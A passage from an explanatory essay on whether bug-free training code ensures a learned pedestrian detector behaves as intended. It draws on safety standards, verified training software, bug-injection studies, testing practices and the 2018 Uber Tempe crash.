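# Does bug-free code ensure that a learned perception model behaves as intended?

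## What "bug-free" and "as intended" mean for a learned perception model

Bug-free code does not ensure that a learned perception model behaves as intended. The code only specifies how a computer fits the model to examples, and the model's output for a new image depends on those examples and on the resulting fit. A training program can run exactly as written and still produce a pedestrian detector that misses people in wheelchairs.

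A learned perception model is a function from sensor data to descriptions of the world. On a road vehicle, the data come from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and the descriptions are statements such as "pedestrian ahead, in this part of the image". Other software, such as automatic emergency braking, acts on these descriptions. Engineers use machine learning for this because they cannot write rules that pick out a pedestrian from millions of pixel values. Instead, they collect examples, and a training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until the outputs fit the examples closely. *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Machine Learning in Production course, raises the question of whether a correct implementation of the learning algorithm produces a good model.

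### How engineers make a pedestrian detector

A detector, for example, receives one camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian", "cyclist", "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

A team first defines the operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, light, speed) in which the system has to work, and sends out camera vehicles to record images in those conditions. People write the recording software and the list of routes, but they don't write the pixels, which the camera records from whoever happens to be on the pavement that day, in whatever light there is.

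Annotators then label the images by drawing a box around each object and assigning it a class, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes, and a missing box, a badly placed box or a wrong class can each damage the finished model. People write the labelling instructions, deciding, for example, whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, and each label is also a human judgement. The team holds out some of the labelled images as a test set to estimate the error rate and trains the model on the rest.

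Before training, engineers choose a loss function, a formula that turns the mismatch between output and label into a number. For classes a standard choice is cross-entropy: if the model gives probability p to the right class, the loss is −ln p. A pedestrian to whom the model assigns p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one to whom it assigns p = 0.1 adds 2.3, some twenty times as much. A further term grows as the predicted box departs from the annotator's box. Training drives down the average over all n examples,

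L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its labels, w the weights, f_w(xᵢ) the model's output and ℓ the loss on that one example.

People write the whole loss function, and in doing so they decide how much each error counts. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard loss functions weight every example equally, whereas safety engineers typically calculate risk as exposure times severity. Exposure is reflected in how often a situation occurs in the data, but severity is left out unless engineers add weights for it or change how often dangerous cases appear in the training set. An unweighted loss therefore gives a child stepping off the kerb five metres ahead the same weight as a figure on the far pavement. Any problem this causes comes from the choice of formula, and it can occur even when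 a programmer implements that formula without a mistake.

Training itself is gradient descent. The program starts, as a rule, from random weights and computes the loss on a batch of images. It works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss (these slopes together form the gradient), then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η∇L(w),

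with η the step size. It repeats this many thousands of times. People write the loop, the architecture of the network (how many layers, and how they connect) and the value of η. The loop sets the weights, and no person chooses them. To a software engineer, according to the slides from Machine Learning in Production, the weights are constants in the learned function, while settings such as the step size resemble compiler options.

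When training stops, the program saves the weights to a file. On the vehicle, another program loads the file, runs each new camera frame through the network, and discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. People write this program and pick the threshold, but the weights determine how the network distinguishes a pedestrian from a lamp post. The same code would have produced a traffic cone detector if the annotators had drawn their boxes around cones.

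### Bugs, specifications and errors

Ordinary software is correct if it meets its specification, a statement of what the program must do that is precise enough to check the program against. Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) gives the example of a function that takes a date and must return the following day in the Gregorian calendar. If it returns 30 February for any input, it has a bug, and nobody would defend it as 99 per cent accurate. If the function meets this specification but the customer needed the Hebrew calendar, the specification is wrong and the function has no bug. In software engineering, verification means checking a program against its specification, and validation means checking that the specification or product meets the customer's need.

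A bug is a defect that makes a program deviate from its specification. The detector's code can contain many bugs. For example, a routine that should scale the boxes along with the image might leave them at their old size. A programmer can expose this bug with one test, and for some training code, engineers can prove that such defects are absent. A wrong prediction, such as no box where a person stands, is called an error or misprediction. It can occur even when every program involved meets its specification. In this example, the program on the vehicle computed f_w for the image, as its specification required.

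According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the terms "error", "fault" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards and domains. The paper uses the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765:2017, in which "error" includes human actions that produce an incorrect result, a "fault" is the manifestation of an error in a software system, and a "failure" is a system's inability to perform a required function. In machine learning, an error is nearly always a wrong output, and the error rate is the share of wrong outputs.

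"As intended" is no easier to define. The International Organization for Standardization's road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (2022) equates intended functionality with specified functionality. It treats intended behaviour as what the developer regards as nominal after allowing for the technology's inherent limits, and says this may differ from what the driver expects. By that definition, a detector with an accepted weakness at dusk could count as behaving as intended at dusk. The ordinary meaning is more demanding, and it makes the question about bug-free code worth asking. It requires the detector to find the pedestrians the vehicle might hit within its operational design domain, even though nobody has an exact definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

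### Is a misprediction a bug?

Kästner recommends avoiding the term "model bug" because learned models lack a specification. The detector's developers have a goal, "find the pedestrians", and images with boxes, which he grants could be seen as a partial specification, but they have no rule that determines the right output for an arbitrary image. The National Academies do treat the data as a learned component's specification, but one that always remains incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Developers also accept that some outputs will be wrong, so one missed pedestrian does not count as a bug in the way that one wrong date does in the calendar function. The difference has little to do with randomness, since most trained models return the same output every time for the same image.

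Kästner argues that training a model is closer to requirements engineering than to coding. A requirements engineer derives a specification from interviews with users, and a training program derives a rule from labelled images. Both generalize from particular observations, and neither can guarantee that the result holds. On this view, the trained model is the specification, and turning it into running software is usually routine. Evaluating the model is then a form of validation, like asking customers what they wanted, and should establish whether the model is good enough for its job. Kästner acknowledges that the comparison makes machine learning look better than it is in one respect, because most models are hard to interpret and people therefore struggle to judge whether they fit the problem.

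Some of the literature on testing machine learning uses "bug" far more broadly. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines an ML bug as "any imperfection in a machine learning item that causes a discordance" between existing and required conditions. The item may be the data, the learning program or the framework (the software library the program runs on, such as PyTorch). The required conditions include robustness and privacy as well as correctness.

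This usage has practical grounds. Low accuracy typically results from data, program and framework together, so a tester who sees a missed pedestrian cannot tell at first where the cause lies. The routine of software testing (report, assign, repair, test again) also suits a missing label about as well as a faulty line of code. Mispredictions, like bugs, tend to cluster on particular kinds of input. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of Kästner's own textbook, gives the hypothetical example of a driverless train's obstacle detector that is right 99.99 per cent of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users.

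Under Zhang and colleagues' definition of a bug, however, the answer is trivially yes. If nothing in the data, the program or the framework causes the model to depart from its required behaviour, it behaves as required, and also as intended if the requirements capture the intention. This answer does not help an engineer, because showing that a detector has no bugs in this sense is the same task as showing that it works.

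The two camps disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) accepts that bugs can originate in code, framework or data, but holds that an incorrect classification does not necessarily indicate a bug in the program, because statistical models cannot guarantee 100 per cent accuracy. Whether a wrong prediction violates the intended behaviour also depends on what the team requires. A single miss does not violate a requirement to miss fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand, but if the requirement is to find every person within 30 metres, each miss at that range is a discordance in the survey's sense. Keeping "bug" for defects in programs and "error" for wrong predictions makes it possible to ask how much correct code contributes to intended behaviour. In these terms, a missing label is a defect in the data, and a missed pedestrian is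 an error whose cause someone still has to find.

### Where safety standards draw the line

Automotive safety engineers make a similar division, between a system that malfunctions and a system that works as built but is not good enough.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. These malfunctions result from random hardware failures, such as a flipped bit in memory, and systematic failures, which include software bugs. The approach rests on the premise that the intended functionality is itself safe, so danger comes only from deviating from it.

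ISO 21448, first published in June 2022 to replace a preliminary version from 2019, covers cases where that premise fails. ISO explains that systems which rely on sensing can behave hazardously "despite these systems being free from the faults addressed in the ISO 26262 series", and adds that this concern is particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning. The standard's central concept is the functional insufficiency, a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has malfunctioned. Examples are a specification that omits an uncommon road sign and a sensor with limited range. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which would be close to the broad usage of "bug", but it distinguishes them from such faults because they call for different measures.

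The standard also sets out how an insufficiency leads to harm. Suppose few of the detector's training images face a low sun. Abrecht and colleagues call this kind of shortcoming a safety concern, meaning the source of an insufficiency. The functional insufficiency here is that the detector recognises people poorly when there is bright light behind them. This has no effect at noon. One winter afternoon, the vehicle drives towards the sun while a man crosses the road ahead. The glare behind him is the triggering condition, a condition of the scene that turns the insufficiency into a wrong output. The detector returns no box, so the emergency brake stays off. This is hazardous behaviour at the level of the vehicle, and it ends in harm if the driver does not brake either. Every program ran correctly in this case. A software defect that darkened the image might also have made the detector miss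 the man, but that case would fall under ISO 26262.

One step in the chain does not always lead to the next. Abrecht and colleagues imagine a network that meets an unfamiliar sign requiring a stop and mistakes it for another sign that also requires one. The output is wrong, but the vehicle still stops as it should. Some insufficiencies lead to hazardous behaviour only in combination with others, so a lidar that detects the man in the glare may be enough to save him. Tracing the chain backwards is harder, because the same wrong output can have different causes. A network may miss a stop sign because its training data contained nothing similar, or because someone has stuck a pattern on the sign that fools it, and fixing one of these problems may not fix the other. Abrecht and colleagues therefore want engineers to start from the underlying concerns rather than the wrong outputs.

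ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends both kinds of analysis to components that contain AI. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a preliminary document that ISO can later turn into a full standard, as it did with ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) still cites ISO/PAS 8800 as a PAS and uses it alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to the paper, the guidelines in ISO/PAS 8800 apply whenever a safety-critical component includes an AI model, particularly where the risks come directly from the model's behavior.

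Their worked example is hands-off driving, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads while remaining responsible for the vehicle. A perception component judges from sensor data whether the road is suitable. Under ISO 26262, engineers grade a malfunction by severity, exposure and controllability. The grades run from ordinary quality management, for low combined risk, through Automotive Safety Integrity Levels A to D, with stricter safety requirements at each level. Abbaspour and colleagues graded unintended activation of hands-off driving as quality management because the driver stays in charge. Their ISO 21448 analysis of the same feature found a hazard that could cause life-threatening injuries, and engineers must assess the remaining risk before setting such a hazard aside. They also illustrated how a latent learning problem in the model could contribute to it.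 They assumed that the remaining risk was too high and did not measure it, so the example is little evidence of how often such cases arise. It does show that a component whose malfunctions rate below every integrity level can still endanger a driver when its hardware and software have no faults.

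## What correct code guarantees, and what coding errors do to a model

Engineers usually look for bugs in training code by running it and examining the results, but this can't show that no bugs remain. A few researchers have instead written training software together with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Their theorems state exactly what bug-free code guarantees.

### A training program with a proof of correctness

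*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) presents Certigrad, a model-training system written in the proof assistant Lean. A proof assistant combines a programming language, a language for stating theorems and tools for constructing proofs. A small separate program checks every step of the finished proof, so people can trust the proof without understanding it. If the code contains a bug, the programmer eventually has to prove something false and cannot continue.

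Their introductory example uses softplus, the function log(1 + exp x), which networks can use to keep a value positive. A programmer needs its slope for gradient descent and writes 1/(1 + exp x). The specification requires the program's output to equal the slope of softplus for every x. At the programmer's command, Lean expands the definitions, applies the standard rules for derivatives, and displays what remains to be proved:

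1/(1 + exp x) = exp x/(1 + exp x).

The two sides agree only at x = 0. At x = π, for instance, the correct slope is 0.959, but the faulty formula gives 0.041. The programmer has therefore found a bug, and the right-hand side is the formula the program should have used. Once the programmer corrects the formula, the same proof succeeds.

Certigrad's main theorem is a larger version of this statement. The system trains models that may draw random numbers as they compute, which means that the loss varies from run to run and training has to lower its average. To find the gradient, Certigrad uses backpropagation, the standard method of working backwards from the loss through every operation in the model. The theorem is

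E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇_θ E[cost(g, X)],

where g is the graph of operations that makes up the model, θ a weight, X the values the operations produce in one run, and cost the loss for that run. The left side is the average of the gradients the program computes, and the right side is the true gradient of the average loss. A single computed gradient may be off because of the random draws, but the deviations average out to zero. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

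The theorem holds under conditions that Selsam and colleagues discovered partly by trying to prove it without them. For example, every operation in the graph needs a unique identifier, and the derivatives and integrals in the equation must exist. They wrote another program to prove that particular models meet these conditions. The proof also exposed two bugs in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results for reuse.

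They assumed standard mathematical facts as axioms instead of building all of mathematics from the ground up. This is risky because an axiom can look harmless and still be false. For example, the axiom that x/x = 1 for every x, without an exception for zero, is enough to prove that 0 = 1, and a proof assistant will then accept a proof of anything. Their first draft of the axioms left out some necessary conditions of this kind. After fixing the axioms, they had to add two conditions to the specification but did not have to change the code.

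To show that verified code can be practical, Certigrad's developers trained the same small model in Certigrad and in Google's TensorFlow library, using MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The loss fell at the same rate in both systems, and Certigrad took 7 per cent longer for each pass through the data. The model was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them. It is not a perception model in the sense used here, because it doesn't describe what the images show.

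Certigrad's developers acknowledge two gaps in the proof. First, it assumes real numbers with infinite precision, but computers use floating-point numbers and round after each operation. Strictly speaking, this substitution invalidates the theorem, although they argue that engineers understand rounding well and could in principle verify it too. Second, Certigrad speeds up its matrix calculations by using Eigen, a library the project did not verify, so the guarantee depends on Eigen computing the same functions as the operations in the proof.

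Even with both gaps closed, the theorem would not cover how a pedestrian detector behaves. The equation has no term for the source of the training data, the accuracy of the labels, or the model's performance on unseen images. Suppose the annotators overlooked every pedestrian holding an umbrella. When the detector draws a box around such a person, its loss goes up because no annotated box matches. A verified program computes the gradient of this loss correctly, and each step moves the weights towards ignoring people with umbrellas. The theorem also covers only a single gradient computation, so it does not guarantee that thousands of steps will end at a low loss.

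The Certigrad proof does let developers rule out a bug in the proven code when a model performs badly. Selsam and colleagues describe a case in Theano, a library then almost a decade old, where a model's loss kept diverging in the middle of training. The developers concluded that a bug was the most likely cause only after various experiments and comparisons with other systems. When the paper appeared, they had found neither the bug nor the set of models it affected. Proving Certigrad correct made building it substantially more work, but the researchers believe they had removed every bug well before they completed the proof. They suggest that other teams could get many of the benefits from a partial proof.

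### Proofs that mention the data

Researchers have also used proof assistants to prove theorems that do refer to new examples. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) gives a machine-checked proof that decision stumps are "PAC-learnable", a standard result in learning theory textbooks. A decision stump classifies an object by comparing one number with a threshold. A crude one might classify an object as a possible pedestrian if it is less than two metres tall.

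PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The theorem guarantees that, with enough training examples, the learned threshold has an error rate of at most ε on new data, except with probability δ. You choose both values: ε is the error rate you can tolerate, and δ is the probability of getting an unlucky set of training examples. For a stump, if ε and δ are both 1 per cent, only about 460 examples are needed.

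In its textbook form, this result assumes that the training examples and the new ones are drawn independently from the same source, and that some threshold classifies all of them correctly. Images from a test vehicle violate the first assumption, because successive frames show the same people on the same street, and images from July may differ from those the vehicle records in December. A detector also has millions of weights instead of one threshold. A proof assistant can establish that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but someone still has to check whether the assumptions hold on the road.

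To formalise the proof, Tristan and colleagues had to write about 2,500 lines of probability theory, because Lean's mathematical library did not yet contain any. They also found mistakes and many missing details in several published explanations of this introductory result, so a team that relies on a pen-and-paper guarantee for a far more complicated system has reason to be careful.

### What happens when researchers add bugs on purpose

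To test whether faulty code produces a bad model, several groups have put bugs into working software. They use mutation tools, which make one small change to a program at a time, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, inserting a "not" or adding 1 to a number. The changes imitate small mistakes programmers make.

Jia, Zhong and colleagues, in *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, produced 1,832 faulty versions of a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They used three implementations, built on Theano, TensorFlow and Keras, and altered both the programs and the libraries. They changed only lines that run during training, yet between 57 per cent (Theano) and 63 per cent (Keras) of the faulty versions ran to the end and gave normal-looking output. Nearly all the others crashed, and four hung.

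Among the versions that finished, the faulty ones did not differ significantly in accuracy from the clean code with Theano or TensorFlow. They did with Keras, but not after the researchers removed five versions with impossible results. One of these reported an accuracy of 884,543, when the maximum is 1, because the tool had changed a division to a multiplication in the lines that calculate accuracy.

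Individual bugs had very different effects. One switched off a layer's activation function, the non-linear step a network needs to represent anything complicated, and accuracy fell. Another halved the number of examples in a batch, and training took about 100 seconds instead of 60. A third made the program take the wrong branch, but both branches led to the same result under the settings in use, so the bug was harmless as long as nobody changed them.

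These results are weaker evidence that the faults are harmless than the headline figures suggest. Jia and colleagues ran each faulty version only once and compared the versions as a group, and some versions can do badly without changing the group's typical accuracy. Fifty versions fell below the normal range of accuracy and ten were above it. When Jia and colleagues ran one version that had beaten most of the clean ones ten more times, its advantage was no longer significant. They also warn that a difference too small to be statistically significant could still be disastrous in a self-driving car.

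Leotta, Olianas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?*, ran a similar experiment on two methods from the scikit-learn library, a small neural network and logistic regression (a simpler classifier based on a weighted sum). They created 1,308 faulty versions and trained each one on nine tabular datasets, such as measurements of flowers and records of heart patients. They counted bugs that had no effect separately from bugs in code that never ran.

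| Result of a training run | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty line never ran | 39% | 51% |
| The line ran and accuracy stayed the same | 25% | 25% |
| The program crashed or did not finish | 27% | 18% |
| The program finished with a different accuracy | 9% | 5% |

Leotta and colleagues conclude that between two thirds and three quarters of bugs are silent. Many of these bugs were in code that their data and settings did not use. Among runs that executed the faulty line, the share with unchanged accuracy drops to 42 per cent for the neural network and 52 per cent for logistic regression.

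The most worrying bugs were rare. Thirteen, about 1 per cent, lowered accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on one dataset and by no more than 5 points on any of the other eight. A team that had evaluated its software only on those eight would have had no reason to suspect a bug. In one of the thirteen cases, the tool had reversed a condition in the logistic regression code. Accuracy did not change on five artificial datasets and fell by less than 3 points on three real ones, but it fell by 38 points on the remaining dataset, which sorts people into eight classes of body mass index. The library's own unit tests missed two of the thirteen bugs, one of which had changed a subtraction to an addition. The count of thirteen depends on the 20-point and 5-point limits, which the researchers chose.

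### Real bugs in PyTorch and Keras

Injected bugs may not resemble the ones programmers make, so Rivera-Landos, Khomh and Nikanjam (2021), in *The Challenge of Reproducible ML*, took real bugs from PyTorch's release notes. They started with 737 bugs that the developers had fixed and discarded those that caused crashes or other visible failures, those that came from users' own code, and those unlikely to affect training. This left 115 bugs. They managed to build PyTorch both with and without the bug for 49 of them, and 18 of those gave usable results.

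For each of the 18 bugs, they trained an image classifier about 50 times with the bug and 50 times without it. The classifier sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a perception model, although the network did not have to locate anything. Only one bug was associated with a statistically significant difference. That bug affected LSTMs, a type of network the experiment did not use, so the researchers treated the result as an outlier. Chance alone would produce about one false positive in 18 comparisons at the 5 per cent level.

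They say only that they have no evidence, on limited data, that the bugs affected performance. At least one of the 18 bugs was in code that the classifier never needed, and a single small network cannot represent everything that people build with PyTorch. The experiment could also have missed small effects. Accuracy typically varied by about 0.3 percentage points between runs of the same version, so even with 50 runs of each version, a bug that lowered accuracy by 0.1 points would often have gone unnoticed. On a test set with 10,000 pedestrians, that drop would mean missing ten more people.

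For *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues read 1,168 closed user reports about Keras, by then TensorFlow's main programming interface. They found 77 reproducible bugs that gave wrong results or behaviour without a crash or an error message. The largest group, 30 per cent, were wrong calculations, and more than half of these changed the model's results completely.

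One user trained a tiny model to 100 per cent accuracy, saved it and immediately reloaded it. Its accuracy fell to 50 per cent because Keras had altered the weights on reloading. Another user set the learning rate (the step size η) to zero, but the weight kept changing. Some of the 77 bugs were trivial by comparison, such as a progress bar that filled the screen with equals signs.

The two kinds of study sample different bugs. Every bug in Tambon and colleagues' collection had effects that a user noticed, so harmful bugs are likely to be over-represented. Jia and colleagues describe this as a survival bias in research on real bugs, since people don't report bugs they don't notice. Their own collection has the opposite weakness, because it includes changes that could not have affected the program. Neither collection gives a reliable estimate of how often a bug in a detector's training code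 would harm the detector. All of these studies also used small models and now-outdated library versions. They do establish that software with a bug can still produce a model with normal accuracy, and that the same bug may do serious damage with other data.

### Why training hides bugs

In most programs, nothing compensates for a wrong calculation. Training is different, because gradient descent can work around a fault. If the program computes a gradient g where the true gradient is ∇L(w), a small step changes the loss by roughly

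−η g·∇L(w).

The loss falls even if g is wrong, as long as the product g·∇L(w) is positive, meaning that g points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient. Both the faulty softplus slope in Certigrad's introductory example and the correct slope are positive for every x. For a weight that feeds into a single softplus, the bug therefore changes the size of the step but not its direction. Training may take longer or end with different weights, but the loss still falls. In a deep network, several wrong factors can combine to reverse the direction for some weights, and training may then fail visibly.

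The weights also adapt to whatever data the program gives them. Suppose a bug in the image loader swaps the red and blue channels. The detector then trains on pictures with bluish faces and orange skies, but it may learn almost as well as it would from correct images, because pedestrians keep their shapes. The held-out test images pass through the same loader, so the test score looks normal. But if the program on the vehicle loads images correctly, it exposes the fault by giving the detector colours unlike those in its training data.

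Even when a bug lowers accuracy, engineers may not recognise it as the cause, because nobody knows what accuracy the correct program would have reached. Software engineers call a means of deciding whether an output is correct a test oracle. A tester of the calendar function in Kästner's textbook can look up the right date, but there is no oracle for the accuracy of a newly trained model. Low accuracy may also result from the data or the loss function, as Leotta and colleagues point out, or from chance. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which identical training runs differed in accuracy by around 10 per cent. An engineer who sees a disappointing score will often adjust the settings and train again, and the bug remains in the code if the new score is acceptable.

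Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect bugs. Because it is an average over many examples, it can hide a fault that affects only one class or one kind of scene. Ordinary variation between runs can also hide a small fault that affects every example. The code that computes accuracy may have bugs too. Anyone would question an accuracy of 884,543, but the team would probably accept a figure of 0.93 that a bug had raised from 0.90.

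### How engineers test training code

Because the final score reveals so little, engineers test parts of the training program for which they do know the right answer.

Gradients are one such part. In a gradient check, the engineer increases one weight by a small amount h, then decreases it by the same amount, and compares

(L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h

with the slope that backpropagation computed. For softplus at x = 1, this calculation gives 0.731. The correct formula gives 0.731 as well and the faulty one 0.269, so the check exposes the bug at once. At x = 0, both formulas give 0.5 and the bug passes, which is why engineers repeat the check at several random points. Certigrad's proof covers every x, while a gradient check covers only the points someone tried. It also needs two evaluations of the loss for each weight, so for a network with millions of weights engineers usually check a sample,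 or a smaller version of the network.

A gradient check tests only whether the program correctly computes the slope of the loss as coded. If the loss itself is coded wrong, the check still passes as long as the slope matches the wrong loss. Selsam and colleagues describe a way to catch some of these mistakes. In their example, an engineer works out a formula by hand for the average of a random quantity and gets one sign wrong. The engineer then tests the formula with a simple simulation that draws many random values and averages them. For a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the right answer is −3.42, but the formula with the wrong sign gives +0.58. A few thousand draws are enough to tell these apart.

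Another common test is to train on one small batch, perhaps eight images, until the network has memorised it. A modern detector has far more weights than it needs for this, so the loss should fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, something is broken. For example, the gradient may not reach some of the layers, or the program may be pairing images with different wrong labels at each step. The test takes minutes, but it is poor at catching bugs that stay the same from step to step, because the network can memorise wrong boxes as easily as right ones. A routine that shrinks the images but leaves the boxes at their old size would pass. Engineers find that kind of bug by drawing the boxes on the images just before they enter the network.

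Engineers can check larger pieces of software with differential testing, in which they run two implementations on the same data. Any disagreement indicates a possible bug in at least one of them. Herbold and Tunkel (2022), in *Differential testing for machine learning*, explain that this suits neural networks because libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow let the user specify the layers, the loss and the training procedure in full, so an engineer can build the same network in both. The paper also describes CRADLE, a tool that found bugs by comparing the outputs of different libraries, even though its developers tried it on only a few models.

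The method worked less well when Herbold and Tunkel applied it to other kinds of classifier in four general-purpose libraries. They often could not configure two implementations to do the same thing, and implementations that should have matched disagreed too often for them to identify likely bugs. Only a lenient comparison, which counted a disagreement when the predicted classes differed significantly, avoided large numbers of failed tests. Two implementations may also agree because they share a mistake, which Leotta and colleagues caution can happen when the same developers write both.

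Engineers can also build checks into the training program that stop it or raise an alarm as soon as something happens that should be impossible. After each step, the program can confirm that the loss is finite, that the weights it is supposed to train have changed, and that the others have not. Two such checks would have caught the Keras bugs that users reported. One confirms that no weight changes when the learning rate is zero, and the other confirms that a saved and reloaded model gives the same outputs as before for the same images. Because these checks run during training, they can find a fault on the first day of a run that might otherwise last for weeks.

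The vehicle's software needs the same attention because it has its own code for loading the weights and preparing the images. A team can run recorded camera frames through both the training software and the vehicle's software and compare the resulting boxes one by one. The boxes should match apart from small rounding differences. This comparison would reveal swapped colour channels in the training loader, unless the vehicle's programmers had copied the faulty lines.

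## What can be specified and proved about a trained network

If a team's training code and vehicle software pass every check, the vehicle's computer computes f_w, the function that training produced, exactly as the programmers intended. To prove that f_w itself behaves well, the team needs a specification to prove it against. The calendar function's specification fits in one sentence, but nobody has written a specification for a pedestrian detector. Researchers have therefore looked for narrower statements that they can write down and check.

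### Why nobody has defined a pedestrian in pixels

A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is a list of about 6.2 million numbers. A specification over pixels would be a rule that takes this list and returns "yes" exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. A rule that required an upright shape with a head and two legs would miss a man in a wheelchair and a woman half hidden by a parked car, and it would wrongly accept a person pictured on a bus-shelter poster. The rule would also have to define "head" and "leg" in pixels, and the numbers that make up a leg all change when a cloud covers the sun.

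People recognise pedestrians without following any rule they could write down. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) discusses this as Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". The National Academies find it unclear how anyone would specify that an image contains a car.

For many programs, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm that a list is in alphabetical order without knowing how the computer sorted it. But a program that checks whether an image contains a pedestrian has to recognise pedestrians. A complete rule for deciding from the pixels whether a pedestrian is present would itself be a detector, so nobody would need to train one.

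The pixels are only evidence of what is in the street, and they don't always show whether a person is there either. A distant figure may take up only a dozen pixels, and a mannequin can produce the same image as a person.

### Labelled images as a specification

Without a rule, the team relies on its labelled images, which are only a partial specification. There are 256^3072 possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, a number with about 7,400 digits, so even a billion labelled images leave almost every input without a prescribed answer. According to the National Academies, safety then depends on the assumption that the model responds smoothly, meaning that an input between training examples should get a response between their labels. They add that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty satisfying this assumption.

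Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose that engineers write requirements for the data before collecting it and treat the test data as the requirements specification. Teams usually split one pool of images into training and test data, so the test set reflects whatever the camera vehicles recorded. In the paper's example, 40 per cent of the test data must come from fine days, 30 per cent from fine nights, 20 per cent from rainy days and 10 per cent from rainy nights. Each condition also has a performance requirement, such as recognising 90 per cent of pedestrians by day and 85 per cent at night.

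A team can check requirements like these, but a detector that meets them could still miss every wheelchair user, as in Kästner's example of a train's obstacle detector.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

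The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of what the perception software reported.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the Volvo |
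| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, fully in its path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but its perception errors did not have to be fatal. The sensors detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked it until the crash. How the vehicle responded to the changing classifications depended on rules that people had written.

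Under one rule, the software stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's classification changed. The woman had been moving steadily towards the Volvo's lane, but after each change the software treated her as a new object with no past movement. Under another rule, the software predicted that objects classified as "other" would stay where they were. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it might have predicted that the woman would cross if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

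Further rules took effect 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software detected an emergency. It suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert her when that second began. Uber said it added the delay out of concern that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

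Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while driving the car. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked.

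Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the NTSB says the lack of emergency braking was consistent with the design. A proof that the code met its specification would have confirmed the specified one-second wait. In ISO 21448's terms, rules like this one were insufficiencies of specification, and the unstable classification was an insufficiency of performance.

The rules were written in a form people could read, so people could have criticized them before the crash. Uber has since changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when that can only reduce the force of a crash. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

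### Rules that cover part of the task

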